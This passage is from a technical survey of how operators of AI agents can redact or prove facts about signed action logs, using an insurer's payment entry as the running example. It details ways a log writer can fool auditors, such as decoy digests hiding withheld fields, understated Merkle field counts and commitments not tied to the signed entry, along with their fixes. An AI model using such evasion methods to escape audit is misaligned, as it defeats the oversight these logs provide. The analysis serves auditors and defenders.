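    "_sd": ["<digest of type>", "<decoy>"]
  },
  "constraints": [{"...": "<digest of spend_limit>"}]
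}
```

Step 3 differs slightly from RFC 9901. The standard hashes the encoded string, whereas Mih hashes the list itself, so the same salt, name and value give different digests. Software written for SD-JWT can't check a Capsule without changes.

Mih allows writers to hide ten named fields and any constraint record. Everything else has to stay visible:

| Part of the record | Hideable | Always visible | Why it stays visible |
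|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | operator, agent identity and version | format versions, record and action identifiers, action type, time | auditors need these to parse, match and order records, and a log may need the action type to decide whether to accept one |
| Verdict | class of reason, authority reference, digest of private reasons | decision, type of approver, human involvement | they are the core of the verdict |
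| Effect | detailed type, outside reference, reversibility, grade of evidence | status, digests of request and response | auditors need them to tell a confirmed effect from a mere attempt |
| Checks | each constraint record | the list, with a placeholder for each hidden record | software can count the hidden records |
| Compliance | framework tags | none listed | |
| Summary and links | none | assurance summary, links to earlier records | anyone can recompute the summary from the evidence, and the links hold the chain together |

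If the request digest is a plain hash, like the one in Sharif's draft, someone could uncover the request by guessing its contents and comparing hashes. The insurer may not hide the digest.

A constraint record would almost give the reinsurer what it needs. In Mih's example, a check named `spend_limit` has the result "pass", which would show that the payment was within the limit without showing the amount. However, the example doesn't include the limit, and the reinsurer has to trust the writer that the result is correct.

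The auditor's software confirms that the record uses SHA-256 and that every digest has the right length. It then hashes each disclosure and looks for the digest in the part of the record where the field belongs. It reports any disclosure that matches no digest, appears twice or opens a field that should have stayed visible. Finally, it puts the opened fields back into the record, discards the remaining digests and runs the ordinary Capsule checks on the result. It checks only the identifier against the signed version, so the identifier is the same for every recipient.

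If a required field is still hidden, the overall result is a failure, and a note names the field. In the draft's example, that field is `operator`. This conflicts with the draft's opening scenario, in which a company proves to someone that a check blocked an action, but that person isn't entitled to know which operator was behind it. The software would report that proof as failed. Two views of one Capsule also share an identifier and every digest, so they can be linked, contrary to the draft's claim that salts make the digests unlinkable across verifiers.

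### What decoys do to an audit

RFC 9901 and the Capsule draft both require software to ignore any digest that has no matching disclosure. Mih has software treat each such digest as a decoy and recommends putting at least one decoy in every `_sd` list, with the number of decoys chosen so that nobody can derive it from the number of hideable fields.

Decoys protect people when the mere existence of a field would reveal something about them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a membership number that appears in a token only if the person belongs to a group.

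In an audit, decoys protect the operator. Suppose the insurer's software puts the fraud-list warning in the effect part of entry 5 and hides it. The draft forbids this because the warning isn't among the hideable fields, but software can detect the violation only if the insurer opens the digest. If the insurer doesn't open it, the digest looks like a decoy and the entry verifies.

If the writer always pads its list of digests to the same length with decoys, the method is in effect transparent, meaning that nobody without the salts can tell whether a field was withheld. Eight digests with seven disclosures could mean seven fields and a decoy, or eight fields of which the insurer withheld one.

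For audits, a salted "none" is better than a decoy because the insurer can open it to show that there was no warning. With a decoy, an honest insurer can't prove that it is hiding nothing, because the writer threw away the random bytes used to make it. If the writer kept those bytes, the insurer could reveal them to a regulator to show that the digest did not come from a field.

For constraint records, however, the draft requires software to report how many remain unopened. Suppose entry 5 had three checks, for the spending limit, the approval and the fraud list, and the insurer opened only the first two. The regulator's software would report one undisclosed record, and the regulator could ask for it. The count doesn't show whether the hidden check passed. It is only an informational finding, so the overall result can still be "ok", and software that checks only that result will miss the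 count.

The count may not be exact. The draft provides for decoys only in `_sd` lists, but one of its verification steps also treats unopened constraint records as decoys. If writers may put decoys among the constraints, the count is an upper limit. Either way, a count of zero means that no recorded check is hidden, so a regulator should insist on seeing every constraint record.

### Committed arguments and encrypted events

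With *Mandato*, the reinsurer would get a better answer about the spending limit. Each log record contains the outcome of every rule the software applied and a reference to the signed mandate those rules are based on. A mandate can set a numeric range such as "at most 10,000 euros", so a reinsurer with both the record and the mandate would know which limit the payment met.

The amount can appear in the log as a hash commitment. The paper presents this as a way to avoid keeping personal data in bulk, but somebody still has to keep the value so that the commitment can be opened later. The paper doesn't explain how the writer forms the commitment or whether it includes a salt.

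*Agent Flight Recorder* uses encryption. Its log has a short record for each event, with the tool name, the time and a hash of the full event. The recorder encrypts the full event and stores it elsewhere. It derives the keys in two steps, first one for each "epoch", or batch of consecutive events, and then one for each event:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(master secret, epoch *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event *i*)

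HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three event keys, decrypts those events and compares their hashes with the log. Each key decrypts a whole event, so the insurer can't show the approval in entry 5 without also showing the recipient. The paper mentions no salt in the event's hash, so guessing the event's contents may be possible here too.

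A larger weakness, which the authors concede, is that anyone who obtains *K*ₜ, for instance through a subpoena, can compute the key of every event in that epoch. They therefore claim selective disclosure only for "cooperative" audits. Their main tests used epochs of 100 events. At that size, a court that demanded the epoch key to examine one payment would also get access to 99 other events, many of them perhaps from other clients' claims. If each field has its own independent random salt, there is no shared key to demand, although a court can still order the insurer to hand over all the salts.

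### Erasing data while the chain stays valid

Sharif's tombstones break a link in the hash chain when an operator erases an entry. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing the decision and a digest of the content in each log row, but not the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the software empties the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The old hashes don't change, so the chain still verifies and still proves what was decided.

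Erasing the content leaves the digest in place, however. If the digest has no salt, someone could still work out a short message by guessing. The operator can prevent this by salting the digest and destroying the salt along with the content.

The design is also less useful to outsiders than to the operator. It authenticates each user's message with a secret key that the software holds too, so the operator could have produced the same proof itself. The paper acknowledges that such a record won't convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator.

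Erasure is more awkward in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Deleting an event key achieves nothing, because anyone with the epoch key can recreate it. The paper therefore calls for destroying or re-wrapping the epoch key, which affects every event in the epoch. But by the paper's formula, anyone with the master secret can recreate the epoch key too. It would be simpler for the insurer to delete the encrypted event, provided it can find every copy.

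### Signed decision receipts

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each decision on whether an agent may use a tool. An "allow" receipt for entry 5 would show that the policy permitted the payment, but another receipt, issued afterwards, would be needed to show that the agent made the payment.

The first version of field hiding for these receipts was a separate extension, VeritasActa's *Commitment-Based Receipts*. It replaces every field with its own salted hash and derives all the salts from one master secret. This makes storage easy, but anyone who steals the secret can open every past receipt. Destroying the secret erases everything at once, unless the operator uses a separate secret for each person.

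Farley's August 2026 revision makes field hiding an optional part of the draft and changes the design. The receipt's writer puts the salted hashes in a Merkle tree and includes only the root in the signed receipt. The draft recommends a fresh random salt for each field. This design is not SD-JWT, which the draft recommends for anyone who doesn't need a tree.

For entry 5, the tree saves space only when the insurer shows very few fields. Showing one field takes three hashes, or 192 characters in the draft's hexadecimal form, while SD-JWT's eight digests take 344. Showing six fields takes three hashes for each, or 1,152 characters in total. The Merkle scheme for redaction needs only two hashes for the same six fields because it checks them together.

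The tree also lets an operator understate the number of fields. The insurer states the number with each proof, but the signature covers only the root. The draft sorts fields by name, so the first four in entry 5 would be agent version, amount, approval reference and policy version. The proof for each of these ends with one hash that covers the other four fields. The insurer can claim that this hash is a single fifth field, and the proofs will still verify, since nobody can tell from a hash how many fields it covers. The regulator would believe the entry had five fields instead of eight. Signing the number along with the root would prevent this.

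Under the draft, a receipt can list the evidence behind a decision, such as an identity check, with a status and a source. The operator may hide the whole item but may not show the status "satisfied" while hiding the source, because the reader couldn't judge whether an independent party had confirmed it. This rule would be worth adopting elsewhere.

Neither Mih nor Farley specifies how to tie a set of disclosures to a particular recipient, as the optional second signature in SD-JWT does.

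### What exists beyond the drafts

SD-JWT is the only finished standard here, and its use with agents has so far been mainly for permissions. The *Agent Trust Profile*, a preview extension from OpenWallet Foundation Labs, uses it for tokens that specify what an agent may do, not for logs of what the agent did.

The Capsule draft on field hiding expires on 21 December 2026. Its lists of fields may be out of date because it builds on revision 01 of the main Capsule draft, which Mih had updated to revision 06 by 24 November. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-action-capsule* (2026), a feed from the main public index of Python software, lists a package from 11 June described as "name claim; implementation to follow".

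| Design | Specified | Built and measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mih | hideable fields, encoding and checks | only a placeholder package in June 2026 |
| Farley | receipts, with optional field hiding | several packages for receipts, none listed as supporting field hiding |
| VeritasActa | one salted hash per field | a demonstration with three receipts |
| *Mandato* | mandates and log structure | under construction, with a test plan but no results |
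| *Agent Flight Recorder* | log, and encryption by event | a prototype of about 1,500 lines; tests of the log but not of the encryption |
| *aiAuthZ* | log, and erasure of content | a working system that passes all 58 of its tests, some of which cover erasure |

The log in *Agent Flight Recorder* adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. None of the five configurations tested included encryption, so the measurements don't show how much overhead selective disclosure would add.

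None of these works reports an operator hiding single fields of an agent's log in production. Farley cites more than 10,000 downloads a month for the receipt software, but downloads don't show how many operators use it. The listed packages produce receipts without hidden fields.

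## What can a zero-knowledge proof show about a hidden record?

A zero-knowledge proof can show the reinsurer that the amount in entry 5 is at most 10,000 euros without revealing the amount, which redaction can't do. The condition "at most 10,000 euros" is the predicate. The hidden data is the secret input, which most papers call the "witness".

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof involves a prover, here the insurer, and an auditor, here the reinsurer. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, lists three properties that a proof system needs, citing a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff:

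- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the auditor rejects, however the prover cheats.
- Zero knowledge: a program without the secret input could produce a record of the exchange that looks like a real one.

Each property may fail with negligible probability. (Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with whether a log contains every event.)

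A proof with the third property can still be useful even though anyone could fake it, as an identification protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows. Gopalakrishna gives an example with small numbers. All calculations are modulo 23, where the powers of *g* = 2 repeat after 11 steps. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and everyone knows *y* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. The prover picks a random number, *w* = 3, and sends *a* = 2³ = 8.
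2. The auditor sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. The prover sends *z* = *w* + *ex* = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that *g*^*z* = *a* · *y*^*e*. Both sides are 9 modulo 23.

A cheat who doesn't know *x* can prepare a correct answer to only one challenge, because correct answers *z* and *z*′ to two challenges *e* and *e*′ would be enough to compute *x* as (*z* − *z*′)/(*e* − *e*′) modulo 11. The cheat therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of success in this example, and practically none in a real group, which offers more than 10⁷⁵ challenges.

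Anyone can fake the exact record above without using *x*, by choosing *e* = 5 and *z* = 5 first and then computing *a* = *g*^*z* · *y*^(−*e*) = 8. The record therefore can't contain any information about *x*. The real exchange convinces the auditor only because the prover had to send *a* before learning *e*.

### The statement about entry 5

For a signed log, the public part of the statement consists of the writer's public key *pk*, the root *R* of the log's Merkle tree, and the predicate *P*. The secret input consists of the entry *m*, its signature σ, and its path, meaning the neighbouring hashes that lead from the entry up to the root. The insurer proves that it knows an *m*, a σ and a path for which

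Verify(*pk*, σ, *m*) = 1, Root(*m*, path) = *R*, and *P*(*m*) = 1.

The proof shows that the writer signed the entry, that the entry belongs to this log, and that it satisfies the predicate. If the writer signs only the root, the reinsurer can check that signature in the ordinary way, and the proof has to cover only the path and the predicate.

The predicate *P* has to identify the specific entry, for example by its claim number and its position in the log. If *P* were only "The log contains a payment of at most 10,000 euros", the insurer could prove it using any small payment from that day, even if entry 5 were a payment of 50,000 euros.

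Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Roughly, these are the statements that a computer can check quickly given the secret input. They include almost anything an auditor might ask software to check about a record, so the practical question is how much computation a given proof takes.

### Proving that 7,350 is at most 10,000

A salted hash of the amount is no help with the arithmetic, because hashing destroys every relation between numbers. A Pedersen commitment preserves sums and differences:

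*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are fixed elements of a group of prime order *q*, usually points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. (*H* is a point here, not the hash function.) The amount is *v* = 7,350, and *r* is a random number that acts as a salt. The number *k* for which *H* = *kG* must be unknown to everyone.

The commitment hides the amount perfectly. For every other amount, exactly one *r* gives the same *C*, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the real amount. But the commitment binds the insurer only as long as the insurer's computing power is limited. If the insurer found a second way to open *C*, with *v*′ and *r*′, it could compute *k* = (*v* − *v*′)/(*r*′ − *r*). Finding *k* is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer.

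Every amount fits *C* with some *r*, so proving that a suitable amount exists would be pointless. The insurer has to prove that it knows a suitable amount and the matching *r*, as the prover in Schnorr's protocol proves that it knows *x*.

The reinsurer can subtract the commitment from the cap without knowing the amount:

*D* = 10,000*G* − *C* = (10,000 − *v*)*G* + (−*r*)*H*

*D* is a commitment to 10,000 − *v*, which is 2,650. The insurer must show that this number isn't negative. Arithmetic in the group wraps around at *q*, a number with more than 75 digits, so a negative result would appear as a huge positive number. If the payment had been 12,000 euros, the number in *D* would be *q* − 2,000. The insurer therefore only needs to show that the number in *D* lies between 0 and 2¹⁴ − 1, or 16,383.

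The insurer has to show the same for *C*. Otherwise, it could commit to *q* − 5,000, which behaves like minus 5,000 euros, and *D* would contain 15,000, which would pass the check. Together, the two checks allow only amounts from 0 to 10,000 euros. A range of 13 bits would be too small, because it ends at 8,191 and a valid payment of 9,000 euros would fail.

One way to prove a range is to work with binary digits. In 14 digits, 7,350 is 01110010110110 and 2,650 is 00101001011010. The insurer commits to each digit *b*ᵢ of the amount separately, as *C*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*G* + *r*ᵢ*H*, and chooses the random numbers so that the commitments add up to *C* when each counts at its place value:

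*C* = *C*₀ + 2*C*₁ + 4*C*₂ + … + 2¹³*C*₁₃

The insurer then proves that each *C*ᵢ contains 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, *C*ᵢ equals *r*ᵢ*H*. If it is 1, *C*ᵢ − *G* equals *r*ᵢ*H*. The insurer therefore has to show that it knows the multiplier of *H* for either *C*ᵢ or *C*ᵢ − *G*, without revealing which. It runs Schnorr's protocol honestly for the true case and fakes the other by choosing its challenge and answer in advance. The two challenges must add up to the one the reinsurer sends, so the insurer can choose only one of them freely and must know the real multiplier for the other. Two 14-digit numbers need 28 such proofs.

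Bulletproofs, a method that Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, prove the same ranges with much smaller proofs. In the library that Gopalakrishna uses, a proof for an *n*-bit range takes 32 · (9 + 2 log₂ *n*) bytes, so doubling *n* adds only 64 bytes.

### Replacing the challenge with a hash

So far, the insurer and the reinsurer have to exchange messages. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this need by having the prover compute the challenge as a hash of everything that came before it. The prover still can't choose *a* to suit a known challenge, because any change to *a* changes the hash. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time, so the reinsurer could pass it on to its own auditors.

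The hash has to cover the whole statement. If it covered only *a* in Schnorr's protocol, a cheat could pick any *a*, compute *e*, choose a *z*, and then work backwards to a public value *y* that makes the equation hold. The proof would pass verification even though the cheat doesn't know the secret behind *y*.

Gopalakrishna also includes the details of the request in the hash: a one-time number from the program that checks the proof, the predicate and its version, the identities of both agents, the time, and a reference to the specific action. This stops an agent from reusing the proof for a small order to get a large one approved. It also stops an agent from reusing a proof after the policy changes. If the insurer lowered its cap to 5,000 euros, a proof made under the old version would no longer verify for a new request.

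### Tying the amount to the signed entry

The range proof shows that *C* contains an amount of at most 10,000 euros, but not that *C* is connected to entry 5. The insurer could pay out 50,000 euros, make a new commitment to 100 euros, and give a valid range proof for that commitment. This gap is easy to miss because every equation the reinsurer checks will hold.

The cheaper remedy is to commit when logging. The writer puts *C* in the amount field of entry 5 before signing, and the insurer keeps *v* and *r* separately. If the eight fields form a Merkle tree, the clerk can open the time, amount, policy version and approval reference for the reinsurer, and the amount field shows only *C*. The reinsurer checks the signature, computes *D* itself, and checks the two range proofs. The client, who may see the amount, also receives *v* and *r* and can confirm that they give the same *C*. Gopalakrishna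 recommends a similar arrangement, in which the system that holds the original data signs the commitment. (A further construction ties the proof to protected hardware, but so far only a mock authority stands in for the hardware.)

Signed commitments also let the insurer prove facts about totals. The sum of two Pedersen commitments is a commitment to the sum of the amounts, so the reinsurer could add up the signed commitments for a month's payments, and the insurer could prove that the total is below an agreed ceiling. This avoids the problem that Johnson and colleagues found with signed totals, because the signatures stay on the individual commitments and the reinsurer does the addition. The total is only meaningful if the insurer hasn't left out any payments.

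However, the writer has to decide in advance which fields will need such proofs. If the log contains only salted SHA-256 hashes, the insurer has to prove the result of a program that hashes the hidden entry, follows the path to the root, checks any signature on the entry, reads the amount and compares it with 10,000. This works for existing logs and for any rule that a program can check, but it needs a general-purpose proof system, which translates the program into a long list of equations called a circuit. SHA-256 needs a great many equations because it operates on individual bits. Jing and Qi, whose audit system appears below, instead use Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs.

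Signatures can be more expensive still. Hasbini (2026), in *Authorization Without Disclosure*, estimates that checking lattice signatures, a kind meant to withstand quantum computers, would take 10 to 30 seconds inside a proof and produce proofs of several megabytes. Hasbini's design therefore keeps signatures out of the circuit. The signers sign a public fingerprint of a permission given to an agent. Anyone can check those signatures directly, and the proof only has to show that the hidden permission matches the fingerprint and covers what the agent wants to do. Hasbini was still building this system when the design came out in May 2026. (BBS signatures offer another way round the problem, since their designers made them for use with zero-knowledge proofs.)

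Hasbini rejects Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs because a quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. The amount in a log would stay secret, since the commitment hides it perfectly, but an insurer with a quantum computer could open *C* to any amount. This matters for records that have to convince a court decades from now. Hasbini prefers STARKs, proof systems that rely only on hash functions and have proofs of 50 to 150 kilobytes.

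### A proof gateway for agents

Gopalakrishna built and measured a working system for such proofs in August 2026. Its central part, the gateway, is a small program without a language model. It looks up the predicate that a governance team has written and signed, issues the one-time number, checks the proof, and adds the result to a hash chain that contains no secret values. In the test case, a client's orders may not exceed 10 million dollars, and an agent gets approval for an order of 7.35 million without revealing the amount.

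The software ran on one virtual processor of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon with 4 gigabytes of memory. Gopalakrishna compared Bulletproofs, written in Rust, with the digit-by-digit method, written in about 300 lines of Python so that it would be easy to inspect. The table gives medians for one range statement.

| Range | Bulletproofs: size | Prove | Check | Digit by digit: size | Prove | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
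| 16 bits | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms |
| 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms | 56.5 KB | 1.45 s | 1.50 s |

The paper's main figures for a cap are a proof size of 608 bytes, 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to check. These are for a single 32-bit range, but a cap needs two. Bulletproofs can combine both ranges into one proof, and by the library's formula two 32-bit ranges would take 672 bytes and roughly twice the time. Two 16-bit ranges would be enough for the insurer's cap of 10,000 euros and would fit into 608 bytes.

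Combining proofs helps more as the number of statements grows. A combined proof of sixteen 64-bit statements, enough for eight capped payments, took up 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs. Checking the combined proof took 13.7 milliseconds, compared with 28.5 for the separate ones. Making the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds, so Gopalakrishna suggests making it in the background.

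Eleven adversarial experiments had the intended results. The gateway rejected proofs with a single flipped bit, proofs replayed for another request or another version of the predicate, and predicates without the governance team's signature. The honest software refused to make a proof for an order of $12.5 million. In another experiment, a dishonest prover tried to get around the range limit with a "digit" of 2 and failed in all 2,000 attempts. Gopalakrishna calls this last test a check of the software and not a proof of security, which rests on the underlying mathematics. The timings are also limited evidence because they come from one run on one machine. They are still better evidence than those for Aegis, an earlier proposal for agents, whose proving times were sampled from a probability distribution instead of measured by running the proofs.

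The gateway helps only if an agent has no other way to place the order. In Gopalakrishna's design, the receiving system therefore refuses every governed action that arrives without a valid proof.

### Proofs about a whole log

An auditor often wants to check a property of all the entries together, such as whether every payment came after an approval. Two systems prove statements of this kind, although neither proves that rule.

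*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, an agent sends an auditing service the number of messages of each type, a hash of every message, and a proof. The proof shows that the agent knows messages with these hashes, that each has the right format and exactly one of eight types, and that the counts are correct. The paper also promises proofs of how much text a model processed and of the authenticity of its output, but the circuit it describes covers only format, types, counts and hashes. Messages can be at most 64 bytes long, which is too short for most real tool calls.

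The hashes have no salt, which undermines the privacy. Jing and Qi define privacy by a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives a proof about one of them, and has to identify which one. The attacker can win every time by hashing the first message and testing whether the proof verifies with that hash, although Jing and Qi argue that no attacker can do much better than chance. The proof itself may reveal nothing, but the public values next to it allow the same guessing as any unsalted hash. The system also lacks a link to a signed record, so an agent could invent a session, hash the invented messages, and prove correct counts for them.

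Jing and Qi tested circuits for between 1 and 512 messages and chose 8 messages per session for their main experiment. That experiment used two machines with eight-core AMD processors and agents based on three language models. They report an overhead below 4.14 percent of communication time. This figure is a weak guide to how long proving takes, because agents make the proofs after the session ends, and the paper elsewhere gives 4.14 percent as the share of time that checking takes. The proof system also needs a trusted setup, which produces the keys for proving and checking. Anyone who kept the random numbers from the setup could forge proofs.

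Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, prove a more demanding statement. In their system, an outside analyst works on a data owner's confidential data inside protected hardware. The owner wants assurance that no confidential data leaves, and the analyst doesn't want to reveal the commands, which may be a trade secret. The hardware logs each operation with its inputs' and output's sensitivity on a scale of five levels. Three rules apply:

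- An output is as sensitive as the most sensitive input.
- Only approved functions, such as one that removes names, may lower the level.
- Only data at the lowest level may leave.

At the end, the software hashes the whole log τ into a value *C* and puts *C* into a report that the hardware signs. The proof then shows that

*C* = SHA256(τ) and CheckIFC(τ) = 1,

where CheckIFC is a program that applies the three rules to every entry. (IFC stands for information flow control.) Since *C* covers the entire log, the analyst can't leave out an entry that breaks a rule. An insurer could use the same structure to prove that its agent never sent medical details to an outside tool, provided that its software labels the data correctly.

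Because the hashing takes place inside the proof, it requires much more computation than a range proof. Bing and colleagues measured proving times of 8.6 to 8.8 seconds for three data-analysis tools and 9.3 seconds for fine-tuning a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Proving accounted for 23 to 70 percent of the time their system added. They concede that it is still too slow for interactive work. In an audit after the event, nine seconds for a whole session would rarely matter.

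### Rules that a proof can't check, and answers that reveal too much

Rules about numbers, dates, lists of permitted recipients and the order of events translate well into equations, but a rule such as "letters to clients must be fair" does not. Gopalakrishna makes this point about whether a message is appropriate for a client. If a language model judges this, the system can record the model's input and answer, but it can't prove that the judgement was right.

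Even a perfect proof reveals that someone asked for it. Gopalakrishna notes that an observer can infer from a burst of checks on order limits that a client is trading. A series of answers can also reveal the hidden value itself. If the reinsurer could choose a new cap for every request, it could halve the possible range each time and find the exact amount in entry 5 with 14 questions. A refusal to provide a proof would also count as an answer. The insurer therefore has to limit which predicates it will answer and how often.

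### Proving what the model computed

A record may state that version 3.1 of the claims agent recommended the payment. To prove that, the insurer would have to show that this model produced this output from this prompt, which means proving that the results of billions of multiplications are correct. Such a proof could also show that a given model judged a letter to be fair, but not that the judgment was right.

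Gopalakrishna leaves out such proofs, saying they take too much computation, and cites about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That figure comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system, and is out of date. The zkLLM measurements below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Those for Solberg's own system come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, and those for Anthropic's FlashProve come from both Solberg (2026) and *Maverick* (2026).

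| System | Model | Covered by the proof | Prove | Check | Size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | one run of the model | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 KB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | the next token after a prompt of 1,024 | 58.8 s | about 21 s | 18.8 MB | yes |

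A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make it up. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. FlashProve is the strongest zero-knowledge result. It runs faster when it handles 24 prompts together, reaching about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor, or roughly 9 seconds per prompt.

Sable covers a whole reply and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices, but its proofs leak enough information that, according to Solberg, about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. The auditor also needs to see the prompt and the reply, so Sable would suit the court, which may read the prompt text, better than the reinsurer.

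These proofs still take far more computing resources than running the model. Solberg puts Sable at 41 to 50 times the resources needed for the computation itself. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial set-up needs to read the prompt. FlashProve takes thousands of times as long to prove one token as Gopalakrishna's single processor would need for a range proof that a payment is within its cap.

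A proof may also cover only a modified version of the model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the results change slightly with the order of the additions, so there is no single correct result to prove. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases. It scores 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. An insurer that wanted to prove its agent's decisions this way would have to run the whole-number version from the start.

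Song's alternative leaves the normal model in place. Software records its intermediate results, and the operator later proves that a random sample of the steps is correct within rounding error. With the default 315 samples, an operator could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. Tightening both limits to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Song aims to catch operators that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly doesn't protect against small changes to the output. This is a serious weakness for a payments agent, because a few replaced tokens could be the digits of the amount. The method is also still slow. With a smaller set of 153 samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

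*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a form of sampling that takes much less computation. Committing to all the intermediate results takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a proof takes about 12. But each proof reveals the weights and intermediate values along the sampled path, so the method isn't zero-knowledge.

A proof about the model would also cover only part of what an agent does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only a single run of the model, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of tool calls and steer the agent with them. In the insurer's log, a proof that the model produced the recommendation would not show whether the client's cover in entry 3 or the bank's confirmation in entry 6 was real.

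## Can one signature support both redaction and zero-knowledge proofs?

With the methods described so far, the insurer needs a redactable signature to reveal the approval reference to the reinsurer and a separate range proof for the amount. Some signatures can do both jobs. Most of them come from research on anonymous credentials, which are digital documents that let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without giving their name.

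Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya presented an influential credential system in 2001. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, credit them with identifying a key problem, which is to find a signature that holders can efficiently prove they have without showing it. Ordinary signatures are awkward for this because the signer hashes the message first, so the proof has to cover the hashing too.

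The signature that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya published the following year uses the fields themselves as exponents. For an entry with fields *m*₁ to *m*₈, it consists of three numbers *v*, *e* and *s* for which

*v*^*e* = *a*₁^*m*₁ · … · *a*₈^*m*₈ · *b*^*s* · *c* mod *N*.

All the other values are public, but only someone who knows the factors of *N* can compute *v*. The holder can disguise *v* by multiplying it by *b*^*w*, for a random *w*, and adding *ew* to *s*, so that the equation still holds. The holder then shows the disguised *v* and proves knowledge of the other numbers with a method like Schnorr's. To reveal a field, the holder sends it, and the auditor puts it into the equation.

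### The BBS signature

BBS works in a similar way but is shorter. Its name comes from Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who introduced it in 2004 as part of a larger scheme. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, give the version now in use. To sign entry 5, the writer combines the fields into one point on an elliptic curve and divides it by a secret number:

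*B* = *P* + *dQ* + *m*₁*H*₁ + … + *m*₈*H*₈

*A* = (1 / (*sk* + *e*)) *B*

*P*, *Q* and the eight points *H*ᵢ are public, and *d* is a hash of the public key and some general information. The signature is the pair (*A*, *e*). The auditor doesn't know *sk*, but anyone with the public key can check that (*sk* + *e*)*A* = *B* by using a pairing, a function that exists on certain elliptic curves.

To disclose some of the fields, the insurer goes through these steps:

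1. It picks two random numbers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and computes *D* = *r*₂*B*, *A*′ = *r*₁*r*₂*A* and *B*′ = *r*₁*D* − *eA*′.
2. It sends these three points with the fields it wants to show. The auditor uses the pairing to check that *B*′ = *sk* · *A*′, which holds only if a real signature lies behind the points.
3. It proves that it knows the numbers *e* and *r*₁ that produce *B*′.
4. It proves that it knows 1/*r*₂ and the hidden fields for which (1/*r*₂)*D*, minus *m*ⱼ*H*ⱼ for every hidden field, equals *P* + *dQ* plus *m*ᵢ*H*ᵢ for every shown field. The auditor computes the second half of this equation from the shown fields.

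Two disclosures of the same entry share only the shown fields and general information. For any other entry under the same key, some choice of *r*₁ and *r*₂ would have given the same three points, so even unlimited computing power and the writer's secret key wouldn't help an auditor match the two disclosures.

The hidden fields therefore need no salts in a disclosure. But anyone who has the signature itself, including *A* and *e*, and the other seven fields could test guesses at the amount. To prevent this, either the insurer has to keep BBS signatures out of any log that outsiders can read, or the writer has to sign an extra random value with each entry. The insurer also needs fresh random numbers for each disclosure. If it reused them, two auditors could together compute the hidden fields by subtraction, just as someone with two answers can compute the secret in Schnorr's protocol.

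### Showing the tool and approval, proving the amount

*BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) defines a format in which the holder can disclose, hide or commit to each field. The format is for identity credentials, but it would suit entry 5. The insurer would disclose the tool and the approval reference, commit to the amount, and hide the other five fields.

BBS signs numbers, so the writer hashes each text field into a number. The writer must sign the amount directly as 7,350, because hashing it would make the range proof impractical. The insurer then makes a fresh Pedersen commitment, *C* = 7,350*G* + *rH*. To show that *C* contains the signed amount, it uses the same random number for the amount in the signature proof and the commitment proof, which gives the same answer to the challenge in both. If the amounts differed, one of the equations would fail. Range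 proofs for *C* and 10,000*G* − *C* then show that the amount is between 0 and 10,000.

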